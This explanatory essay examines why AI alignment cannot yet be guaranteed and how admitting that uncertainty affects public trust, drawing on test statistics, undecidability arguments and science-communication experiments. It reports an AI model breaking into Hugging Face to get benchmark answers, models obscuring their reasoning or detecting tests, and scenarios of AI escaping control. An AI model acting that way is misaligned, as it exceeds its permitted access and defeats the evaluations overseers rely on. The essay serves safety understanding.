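# Telling the public that AI alignment cannot yet be guaranteed

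## Why AI alignment cannot yet be guaranteed

An AI system is aligned if its aims and conduct match what people intend, including in situations its training did not cover. The term is needed because developers train a large neural network on large amounts of text and on tasks with measurable results, and then study what it does, instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Such systems can now operate computers, work with one another and carry out research projects, so a mismatch between what people want and what a system does can have effects well beyond a wrong answer.

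At present no developer can show that an advanced AI system is aligned in every situation that matters. This is awkward to tell non-experts. The public, journalists, legislators and investors must all judge or act on claims about AI that they cannot check. Some of them may hear that nobody can promise safety and conclude that disaster is certain, while others may conclude that the experts have found nothing. Most of the evidence on how to avoid these reactions comes from other fields, such as climate science, food safety and vaccination, because few experiments have tested statements about alignment itself. But statements about alignment must convey a technical position that is easy to misdescribe.

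### What a guarantee would have to show

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) distinguished two meanings of alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to achieve the goal someone has given it, which includes following instructions in the right order of priority and working out what a person wants. Value alignment is the ability to hold high-level principles and act reasonably on them when goals are unclear or in conflict, or when the situation is unfamiliar or hostile.

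For example, if a company asks an AI agent to cut its data storage bill, an agent with goal alignment will try to do so, while one with value alignment will also leave the only copy of the payroll records alone, even if nobody told it to. Pachocki grants that the boundary is blurry, since caring about a goal properly means inferring the intent behind it, but he means value alignment when he writes about the subject's long-term importance.

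A guarantee of value alignment would have to cover every situation that matters, and most of those situations have not happened yet. They include requests that no tester thought of, attempts to trick the system, encounters with other AI systems, and times when no human is watching. The guarantee would also have to hold the first time. Manufacturers of most products can learn from early failures and correct them, but this is not an option where one failure could be catastrophic. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and treats it as the most fundamental one in giving AI systems safe motives.

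Other branches of engineering don't require absolute certainty either. An engineer can certify a bridge without driving every possible lorry over it because a theory of materials and loads connects the tested cases to the untested ones. AI developers lack an equivalent theory.

### Why training does not supply one

Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers use a lot of computing power to repeat a fairly simple optimisation step a great many times, and the result is a system too complicated for anyone to describe in full. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in brains. Large training runs are still experiments, and their results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

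One difficulty is generalisation, which is how a system applies what it learned in training to situations that differ from training. More capable systems work on more abstract problems in less familiar settings, so their use differs more from their training. Pachocki says that there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation and that researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

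Pachocki names two main families of alignment training, each with a weakness. One rewards good conduct during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. A grader, usually another AI, compares the model's actions with a written specification or "constitution", and training rewards the actions that fit. This works well in the average case, but it depends on the graders covering the right situations and on the model applying the lesson to the rest. Pachocki gives the example of an OpenAI model that, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), broke into the AI library Hugging Face to get the answers to a benchmark test. The agents kept to a boundary they had learned against manipulating people, but still took other actions that were plainly out of scope.

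The other family of methods relies on the text a model first learns from. Developers write training data that portrays good conduct, or steer the model towards the better-behaved part of what it has already learned. This can fail later if developers train the model hard on very difficult objectives. The model can then learn motivated reasoning, where its thoughts still sound agreeable but justify whatever achieves the goal.

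*You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on the theory of training, argues that most modern alignment techniques shape the training data, and so only indirectly shape a model's internal structure and how it generalises. Developers choose the examples, but the optimisation process determines which rule the model learns from them. Two rules can fit every training example and still give different answers in a new case.

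Training can still improve alignment. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, but he worries that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in general capability.

### Why testing does not supply one either

Without a theory, developers have to check their work by observation. Pachocki writes that the ability to validate alignment techniques is, for now, arguably more important than the techniques themselves. OpenAI's main approach has been to monitor the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Because developers avoid directly rewarding or punishing that reasoning, training does not directly encourage the model to hide anything there. Pachocki writes that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on this tool. Reasoning now mixes with conversation and tool use, which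 developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. He does not consider these problems insurmountable, and hopes that monitors with access to a network's internal activity will help.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, lists three problems with ordinary safety tests. The tests cover too few of the ways people use a model, they over-represent cases that testers picked for being difficult, and models can generally recognise when they are being tested.

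Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in the field, described that last weakness in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, which circulated in September 2026. He argued that models are becoming so aware of their circumstances that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. He expects developers to build measures of alignment and the scores to rise, as they have on every other benchmark. But a model that understands its situation will behave well in a test whether or not it would behave well outside one, so good results will become less and less informative. This problem is not hard to explain to a lay audience. A witness told Canadian legislators, in a transcript on openparliament.ca, that when researchers test models for dangerous behaviour "we start to hear them say that it seems like a test".

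How much this distorts results today is less clear than the argument might suggest. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, rightly or wrongly, changed its success rate substantially. So current models do not automatically behave better when they detect a test, at least in this kind of task. This does little to support a guarantee, because a gap in either direction makes test results an unreliable guide to how a model will behave in use. Selsam is also concerned with more capable models, in situations where they really could escape control.

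### What a clean record can establish

Even if tests were perfectly realistic and a system had passed every one, there would be a limit to what that record could prove. Medicine has a simple formula for this limit. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) was written for surgeons who had begun to report series of operations without a single death or complication. A complication that has not occurred in a series may still occur in the next patient. The paper recommends a rule from the statistician Hanley, now known as the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

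The derivation takes a few lines. Let *p* be the probability that the system fails on any one use, and let the tests be independent of one another. The chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing all *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now look for the failure rate at which a perfect record would be a one-in-twenty stroke of luck:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the failure rate were higher than this, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than one in twenty.

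For a surgeon with 300 patients, the bound is 1%. An AI system may have far more users than that. If a system has passed 10,000 independent tests, the bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. At 100 million uses a day, that bound allows up to 30,000 failures a day.

| Independent tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still compatible with the record, at 100 million uses |
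|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300,000,000 | 0.000001% | 1 |

The figure of 30,000 is an upper bound and should never be quoted as a forecast. The true number might be 12, or zero. Drug regulators have met this problem when using the same rule for side effects that did not appear in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. Statisticians have also warned against using such bounds as estimates in later calculations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using everything known about the risk, and being "candid" rather than "conservative". The arithmetic does show that a system with a spotless test record can still fail a large number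 of times each day.

The formula does not measure how serious a failure would be. A single failure by an agent with access to a power grid could be a disaster, while thirty thousand clumsy replies a day would be a nuisance. No feasible number of tests would lower the bound enough to rule out that single failure.

### Where the bound lapses

The rule of three also requires the tests to be a fair sample of actual uses, an assumption that holds better for surgical patients than for AI. If the sample is not fair, the bound applies only to the kinds of situations the testers sampled.

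Let *q* be the share of real use that resembles nothing in the tests. A clean record provides no evidence about how the system behaves in that share, and in the worst case it fails on all of it. The bound on the overall failure rate then becomes (1 − *q*) × 3/*n* + *q*. With 10,000 clean tests and *q* at 1%, the number of daily failures compatible with the record rises from 30,000 to about 1.03 million. More tests of the same sort will not help much, because they shrink only the first term. The extreme case is a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. All use that it does not take for a test then falls outside the sample, so *q* approaches 1 and the bound approaches 100%, however many tests the model has passed.

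Smaller departures from the assumptions also matter. Ten thousand rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent tests. Tests also provide less evidence if the grader misses failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises anyone reading a report of "zero events" to ask how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If the grader of an AI test catches only half of the failures, 10,000 clean tests provide only as much evidence as 5,000 perfectly graded ones, and the upper limit on failures doubles to 60,000 a day.

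Williams and colleagues tried to address this problem by making tests resemble real use. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted the bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, and later compared the forecast with what happened. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Among the types of forbidden content whose frequency changed markedly, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Models classified the simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as they did real ones.

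The numerical forecasts were more uneven. For GPT‑5.4, they were no more accurate on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. For one type of cheating, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. On a service with 100 million replies a day, that would mean 35,200 cases a day instead of the predicted 1,700. The team traced most of its large errors to imperfect copies of the tools that the model uses in practice, which engineers may be able to fix. The team also set a threshold of about 0.003% of replies, above which it could expect to detect new kinds of misconduct. At the same volume, a behaviour just under that threshold could occur almost 3,000 times a day. Developers can evidently measure everyday misconduct much better than they used to. But everyday conversations never give a model a real opportunity to escape human control,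 so replaying them cannot show what it would do if it had one.

### Kinds of uncertainty

"We are uncertain" can therefore stand for several different conditions, and it helps to have separate names for them.

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could in principle reduce it. Most of what people want to know about alignment is uncertain in this way, such as which rule a model has learned from its training, what goes on inside the network, and how it will act in a new setting. These questions have answers, but researchers do not know them yet.

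*Aleatory uncertainty* comes from chance in the process itself, so it remains even when the process is fully known, as with the roll of a fair die. AI systems have some of this uncertainty because the same request can produce different responses. *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (2026) describes a system that Dhar and Sedoc built at New York University to value companies in the manner of a well-known finance professor. The professor would give the same valuation if asked twice on the same day without fresh news, but the system's valuations vary, with about two-thirds falling within roughly 7% of their average. Dhar and Sedoc could narrow this spread but not eliminate it. They could also measure it by running the system repeatedly, which makes it one of the easier unknowns to report honestly.

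*Quality-of-evidence uncertainty* is doubt about how good the evidence behind a claim is. If a developer reports that a model misbehaved in 0.1% of tests, a narrow margin of error does not show whether the tests resemble real use. Doubts about test detection and written reasoning are also of this kind. When OpenAI released the work on simulated deployment, it acknowledged that the most informative evidence about its models comes from private conversations, which outside evaluators generally cannot see. Outsiders therefore have more of this uncertainty than the developer does, even when both read the same number.

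*Irreducible uncertainty* here means uncertainty that no current method can remove, even if a later one could. Other kinds of uncertainty can also be irreducible in this sense. The randomness in a model's responses is irreducible if developers want to keep the variety. The uncertainty caused by the lack of a theory of generalisation is epistemic, and for now it is also irreducible. Selsam would add the conduct of a highly capable model that knows it is free of human control, since he thinks further experiments will reveal almost nothing new about it. Pachocki is more hopeful about what better monitoring could uncover. They disagree about how long this uncertainty will last, but neither thinks current methods remove it.

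### Not now, never, and will fail

Much confusion comes from conflating three claims: that nobody can guarantee alignment now, that nobody ever could, and that alignment will fail. Each requires different evidence, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The evidence so far supports the claim that alignment cannot yet be guaranteed. Pachocki's statement was more limited than the version people repeat. He wrote that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", a judgement about how fast to go. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that OpenAI later took the same position as a company.

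A mathematical argument supports the claim about "never". In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) start by assuming that half of the problem is solved and someone has written a perfect judge, a program that takes any input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They then ask whether there could be a verifier, a second program that inspects the code of any AI and always determines correctly whether the AI's outputs will satisfy the judge on every input.

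No program can correctly determine, for every AI, whether it is aligned, in the sense of never producing an unacceptable output. If such a verifier existed, a programmer could write an AI that runs a copy of the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. The AI would produce an unacceptable output if the verdict were "aligned" and only acceptable outputs if it were "misaligned", so the verifier would be wrong either way. Alan Turing used this type of construction to prove that no program can determine, for all programs and inputs, whether a program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Alignment in this sense is such a property.

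The theorem rules out a single method that works for all possible programs, but it leaves open whether a particular program can be proved safe. Melo and colleagues make this point themselves. An engineer can start with components that have been proved safe, combine them only in ways that preserve the proofs, and so build an unlimited number of systems with a guarantee. A system that is certain to stop can also be checked, at least in principle. A network with a fixed number of layers, a fixed input length and a limit on its running time will always stop, so an examiner could try every input. There are 2^*L* possible inputs of *L* bits. For 1,000 bits, the length of a sentence or two, that number has about 300 digits. The obstacle for a fixed model is therefore the number of inputs, and methods more efficient than brute force might overcome it.

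A simpler approach is to run the judge alongside the AI and replace any output it rejects with a harmless one. The combined system then always satisfies the judge, but this assumes a judge that captures what people want, and nobody has written one. In addition, when a developer turns a model into an agent that keeps acting on its own results, the agent is no longer guaranteed to stop unless the developer builds in a limit.

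Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that these escapes are too narrow for the systems that people worry about most. He accepts that an examiner can in principle check one fixed, finite system at one moment. But no general algorithm can determine whether a system that rewrites its own code will still be safe after the next rewrite, because Rice's theorem applies again at that level. He concludes that only systems that no longer change what they compute can keep an automatic certificate, and that these are narrow rather than general. This is a serious objection for AI that takes over its own development, but it concerns a single method for all self-modifying systems. A developer might permit only changes that come with a proof of safety. The paper discusses such options, each of which gives up some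 generality, speed or exactness. The mathematics therefore supports the conclusion that universal verification is impossible and that checkable systems involve trade-offs. Whether a very capable system could be built within those limits is an open question.

Dhar and Sedoc describe hard guarantees from today's technology as "practically impossible", which is a weaker phrase than "impossible", but the difference is easily lost. Pachocki told reporters that models' thoughts would get harder to monitor, and Axios used the word "unknowable" in its headline. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), accused Pachocki himself of presenting what science has not yet explained as unknowable in principle, although in his essay Pachocki expresses hope for several ways of improving matters.

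None of this evidence shows that alignment will fail. Lacking proof that a system is safe doesn't prove it dangerous, just as 10,000 clean tests are compatible with 30,000 failures a day and also with none. Predicting failure requires separate reasons, and Selsam offers some. He argues that models develop unintended goals in training and often do extreme things to achieve them, and that the power to overcome humanity would open up new ways of pursuing those goals. He infers that nobody should be confident that a model free of human control would stay within its intended bounds, which follows if one accepts his premises. He also says that models would probably destroy humanity if they reached that level of power, but he bases this on what he calls a good guess about how they would behave. He considers preventing this a hard coordination problem, "but not impossible".

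Other grave warnings do not predict failure. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and thinks the industry is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He said he joined the board because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion.

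A listener who confuses these claims can make two mistakes. *Dismissal* is treating a risk as negligible because nobody has proved that the system will fail. *Fatalism* is believing that a bad outcome will come whatever anyone does, which can happen when a listener takes "not guaranteed now" to mean "can never be guaranteed" or "alignment will fail".

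## How admitting uncertainty affects trust

People who speak for science or government often fear that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Journalists regularly leave uncertainty out of their stories, and doctors hesitate to discuss weak evidence with patients for fear of confusing them. The fear of losing trust has some basis in what psychologists call the confidence heuristic, the tendency to find confident speakers more persuasive. Climate scientists have another reason for caution, because opponents of climate policy spent years calling the science "uncertain" to keep public concern low. An AI developer who says "we cannot guarantee that this system is aligned" appears to risk losing public trust too.

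Dozens of experiments have tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. They covered topics such as unemployment, COVID-19 and sea-level rise rather than AI, so applying their results to alignment requires extrapolation. The results are mostly reassuring when speakers can give a numerical range, but less so when they can't, as is usually the case with alignment.

### Trust in the claim and trust in the source

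Trust in a claim, the belief that it is accurate, can change independently of trust in its source, the belief that the speaker is honest and competent. If a weather forecaster says that rain is likely but that the models have been poor this week, a listener should rely less on the forecast but may think better of the forecaster.

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, measured trust in a figure separately from trust in the organisation behind it, because uncertainty could affect them differently. They point out that a figure with a wide margin of uncertainty is less informative, so some loss of trust in it is sensible. Openness about the margin could also make the organisation seem more trustworthy.

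If a developer's alignment tests can't show how a model will behave in situations they don't cover, people should put less weight on the results. Admitting this would do more damage if it convinced people that the developer was incompetent or hiding something, because they might then also disregard what it says about the risks.

### Figures with a range and figures with a vague caveat

In the first of their five experiments, van der Bles and colleagues gave 1,122 people a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also read a range, here 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read the figure and a sentence saying there was "some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower".

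Everyone then rated their trust in the figure and in the report's writers on seven-point scales. Trust in the figure averaged 4.52 among people who saw it alone and 4.31 among those who saw the range, a difference that was not statistically significant. It averaged 3.51 among those who read the vague sentence. Trust in the writers averaged 4.55 with the figure alone, 4.58 with the range and 4.19 with the vague sentence.

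In later experiments, halving or doubling the range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. Neither did changing "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot". People seem to react more to the presence of a caveat than to its size, at least when they have no context for judging whether a range is wide. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but it also didn't make people think the figure was any less certain than when they saw no caveat. So a light hedge can preserve trust simply because people don't notice it.

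The fourth experiment was about migration, which divides the British public. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the official figures less whatever the wording, but they reacted to the added uncertainty much as everyone else did. The vague sentence again lowered trust in the figure, and no wording lowered trust in the civil servants responsible for it.

The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers of a story on the labour market. Some read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, some read that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9%", and some read the estimate with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers who saw the range thought the figure less certain, but their trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist did not change detectably. The BBC test did not include the vague sentence, so its finding on trust applies only to ranges.

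*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. All read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. One group also read "range between 10% and 34%", and another read that the percentage could be somewhat higher or lower. The range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by only 0.26 points on a seven-point scale, and trust in the people who produced it by only 0.12. The effects on trust in the number varied little between countries, except that the range lowered it more in South Korea.

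Researchers usually report such effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. The table shows changes in Cohen's *d* units, compared with people who read the figure alone.

| Experiments | Trust in the number, with a range | Trust in the number, with a vague sentence | Trust in the source, with a range | Trust in the source, with a vague sentence |
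|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four online experiments combined | −0.15 | −0.55 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.19 | not significant | −0.09 |
| Kerr and colleagues, second study, UK only | not significant | −0.25 | not significant | not significant |

If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.55 means that about 71% of the people who saw the bare figure were more trusting than the average person who read the vague sentence, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For a range (*d* = −0.15), the share is about 56%. Even the largest effect in the table is therefore a moderate shift in opinion.

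The second study by Kerr and colleagues is useful for alignment because it compared the present with the future. Some of its 2,309 British participants read an estimate of the average number of daily COVID-19 deaths in the past week, and others read a forecast for the week ahead. People generally considered the forecast more uncertain, but they did not trust it or its source any less. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used real figures to avoid misleading anyone during a pandemic, and the forecast had a much wider range (371 to 1,081 deaths) than the estimate (439 to 698). It was also a one-week forecast from models that anyone could soon check against events, whereas nobody can check a claim about how a future AI system will behave that quickly.

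### Results across many studies

Experiments on other topics also find a small average effect on the speaker's reputation. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies individually found no effect. The result was the same for the seven studies without major design flaws.

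The review also found weaknesses in this research. Most studies used invented situations with no real-world speaker. What the comparison group read also varied, from a confident statement in some studies to one that didn't mention uncertainty in others. A developer deciding what to say about alignment needs to know how admitting uncertainty compares with both offering reassurance and keeping quiet about it.

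In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined 43 articles and found that messages about epistemic uncertainty made the speaker or message seem slightly more credible (*d* = 0.09) and did not significantly change people's attitudes. Messages about technical uncertainty, which scientists usually express as error ranges, had a small negative effect on attitudes (*d* = −0.15) but none on credibility. A speaker would be unlikely to notice effects this small in a single audience.

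A speaker who admits uncertainty to a large audience may gain some people's trust and lose others', even if average trust stays the same. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a reanalysis of early experiments on environmental health risks found that between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

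Part of the difference may come from what people already believe. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) started from the idea that people who already agree with a piece of evidence will trust it less when the speaker hedges. Someone who is sure that vaccines are safe, for instance, may see a caveat as an unwelcome concession. In the migration experiment, however, prior attitudes did not change how people reacted to uncertainty. In *Too sure or not sure enough?*, Strydhorst and Landrum (2026) suggest that trust may depend on whether scientists express as much uncertainty as a knowledgeable audience will tolerate. If either idea holds for AI, the same sentence about alignment could reassure a sceptic of the technology and irritate an enthusiast.

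### Gaps in knowledge that have no range

In experiments with ranges, the speaker has a range to offer. AI developers have one for some questions. They can estimate, with a margin of error, how often a model gives a forbidden kind of answer in ordinary conversations. But nobody has a comparable range for the chance that a much more capable system would act against human intentions if it had the opportunity.

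Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted 68 experiments with 38,947 participants by the type of uncertainty in the message, and their four types help to locate this problem:

- *Technical uncertainty* is uncertainty that scientists have put into numbers, as a range, a probability or an error bar.
- *Deficient uncertainty* is a known gap in knowledge, which may exist because nobody has done the research or because the answer may never be available.
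- *Scientific uncertainty* is the general possibility that future research will overturn what scientists now believe.
- *Consensus uncertainty* is disagreement among experts or between pieces of evidence.

Most of the harmful effects in the review came from experiments on disagreement. Technical uncertainty had only positive effects or none. Its effects were slightly less favorable in the later work by Guo and colleagues.

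"We cannot guarantee alignment" mainly expresses deficient uncertainty, meaning a known gap in knowledge. Researchers can say what is missing, such as a theory of how a model will apply its training to new situations, but they can't express that gap as a numerical range. Deficient uncertainty includes both gaps that more research could fill and gaps that may be permanent. An experiment on it may therefore group "nobody can guarantee this now" with "nobody ever could", which are very different claims about AI.

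Wording may matter a good deal. In one of the studies that Kerr and colleagues review, people trusted a speaker less after reading "We are not exactly sure how effective [an influenza vaccine] will be" than after a statement with no uncertainty. In another, telling people that an estimate of the UK's GDP would probably be revised as new information arrived did not affect their trust in its source. Gustafson and Rice mention focus groups that rated a similar explanation, that the information was the best available but might change, as one of the most acceptable reasons for scientists to be uncertain. These studies differed in their subjects, so the comparison is only suggestive, but people may object less to uncertainty when it is presented as a normal stage of research. Someone describing alignment could truthfully say that researchers are working on better methods, but could not promise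 that they will succeed.

### An admission on top of a forecast

The psychologist Lauren Howe and her colleagues compared how people respond to a forecast that gives a range of outcomes and to an admission that some effects cannot be predicted. Their study appeared in *Nature Climate Change*, and Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) gives its main figures. A nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults read that scientists expected global warming to raise the oceans by about 4 feet over the next hundred years. Some read only this estimate, some also read a worst case of 7 feet, and others read both the worst case and a best case of 1 foot. Half of the respondents then also read that storm surges could make the effects worse in unpredictable ways, so nobody could measure the full damage.

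The share of people who reported high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher among those who read the full range than among those who read only the estimate. When the storm-surge statement followed the range, the share was 4.9 points lower than among those who read only the estimate. These figures imply that the additional admission lowered the share by nearly 13 points. Neither education nor party affiliation changed the pattern.

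In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, her account of the study, Howe suggests that the range might help because a single figure for sea level a hundred years from now could look overconfident. Few people expect the temperature to match a weather forecast exactly, and they may expect even less precision from a forecast for the next century. This may also explain why the range raised trust in this study, while ranges around current statistics and a one-week forecast did not.

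The storm-surge statement resembles an honest account of AI risk, in which some effects are measurable and the most serious ones are not. The study therefore seems like bad news for anyone talking about alignment, but two details make it a weaker guide than this resemblance suggests.

The harm depended on what people had read first. According to a summary by Giesbrecht, in *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts*, the storm-surge statement lowered trust only among people who had read the full range, and made no difference to those who had read only the estimate, or the estimate and the worst case. If someone has just learned that the answer lies between 1 and 7 feet, hearing that the real damage is unpredictable seems to take that knowledge away. A speaker who never offered a range may lose less trust, and for most questions about the alignment of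 advanced AI, there is no range to offer.

Along with the admission of ignorance, the statement described more intense storms, surges as high as 20 feet and sudden floods in cities. Giesbrecht reports that the researchers suspected this description drew attention to the worst case. The experiment can't show whether people reacted to the frightening picture, the lack of bounds or both.

Howe advised scientists to consider emphasising uncertainty that has predictable bounds, without overwhelming the public with factors that nobody can quantify. The bounded uncertainty about sea level covers much of what people need to know. But an AI developer who followed this advice would report the error rate in everyday conversations and play down untested situations, where a catastrophic failure is most likely to occur.

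### Doubt about the evidence itself

*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) examines how people react to doubt about the quality of the evidence behind a figure. Doubt of this kind is often the main difficulty with alignment.

In April 2020 the researchers told 1,942 people in the UK that about 8 in every 100 people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. One group read only this. A second group also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain because experts disagreed, and a third read that it was uncertain because there was a lack of data. Compared with the first group, trust in the information was lower by a *d* of 0.24 in the second group and 0.28 in the third. Both groups were also less willing to base their own decisions on the figure, and less likely to want the government to do so, by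 a *d* of about 0.2.

A month later, one group in a second study read "The quality of the evidence could be high or could be low", which doesn't indicate whether the evidence is good. Yet they too trusted the figure less and intended to use it less than people who read no comment on quality. Across all three studies, with 6,489 participants in total, people responded to evidence of unknown quality much as they did to evidence of low quality.

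Saying that the evidence was good did little to raise trust. In the second study, people trusted the figure a little more when they read that experts agreed, but not when they read that there was plenty of data. Overall, the groups told that the evidence was high quality did not differ significantly from people told nothing about its quality. People seem to assume evidence is reasonably good unless told otherwise. If the same is true of AI, a developer who publishes a good safety score without discussing the test will leave many readers more confident than they should be.

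Trust in the information fell about twice as much here as it did when people were given a range in the earlier experiments, although less than the largest fall caused by a vague caveat. What people said they would do also changed. Explaining why the evidence was weak did not soften the reaction, so a developer can't count on a good explanation of, for example, why models recognise tests to keep people's confidence in the results.

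This difference may arise because people given a range know roughly where the truth lies and can still use the figure, whereas a warning about quality gives them no way to work out how wrong the figure might be. People prefer known risks to unknown ones, which psychologists call ambiguity aversion. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range's precision may also make an admission of uncertainty look less like incompetence.

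However, the main results of Schneider and colleagues concern the information and its use, and don't show what people thought of whoever supplied it. The fall in trust was also largely appropriate, because low-quality evidence deserves less weight and a warning about it should change some people's minds.

More recent trials suggest that the size of the reaction depends on the audience. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* describes parallel randomised trials in Norway and the United States that compared ways of presenting the uncertainty in an earlier study of whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. In Norway, adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary made people trust the information less. In the United States, the fall in trust was much smaller and not statistically significant. Reporting the uncertainty also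 made people less likely to say they would wear glasses, a logical response to weaker evidence of a benefit.

### When acceptance falls and trust rises

Vaccination shows most clearly that people can trust a speaker without agreeing to what the speaker wants. During the pandemic, some researchers called for "radical transparency", meaning that authorities should disclose unwelcome facts about vaccines even if this led fewer people to get vaccinated. Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested the effects of this policy in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance* (2021). Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks increased trust but made people less willing to accept the vaccine.

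This trade-off is painful for a health authority, because more people die when fewer accept a good vaccine. The equivalent for AI would be people becoming less willing to use a system, or to let a company release it, after hearing that nobody can guarantee its alignment. A developer may see this as a loss, but for the public it could be a reasonable decision based on accurate information. The experiments also dealt with known drawbacks rather than missing knowledge, so they are better evidence about candour in general than about admitting uncertainty.

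Admitting uncertainty early can also limit the loss of trust if the news later gets worse. The commentary *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues on communicating the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines. Admitting uncertainty at the start did not necessarily reduce trust. When people later learned that the vaccine worked less well than they had been told, trust in the government representative generally fell, but it fell less among those who had first been told about the uncertainty.

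Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, used a similar sequence with 800 people. A fictitious health authority announced, with or without admitting uncertainty, that a new vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle. The finding later changed. Admitting uncertainty protected the authority against a loss of trust. Most other experiments measure trust within minutes of a single message, so they miss this benefit. The benefit may be important for AI, because developers keep finding new kinds of misbehaviour in systems they have already released, and a company that promised safety would have to retract its promise each time.

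These delayed benefits depend on people remembering the original admission and connecting it with the later news. In an experiment, people receive both messages close together from the same speaker, but in public life months may pass between them, and most people who hear about an AI incident won't have read the developer's earlier statement.

### The closest match to alignment

One group in Schneider and colleagues' second study read that the evidence could be of high or low quality. Of these results, that group's is the closest fit for "we cannot guarantee that this system is aligned", because AI developers' own test results could also be of high or low quality. Howe's experiment better matches the situation of a developer who has already published a forecast with a best and worst case, and then has to add that some consequences lie outside it.

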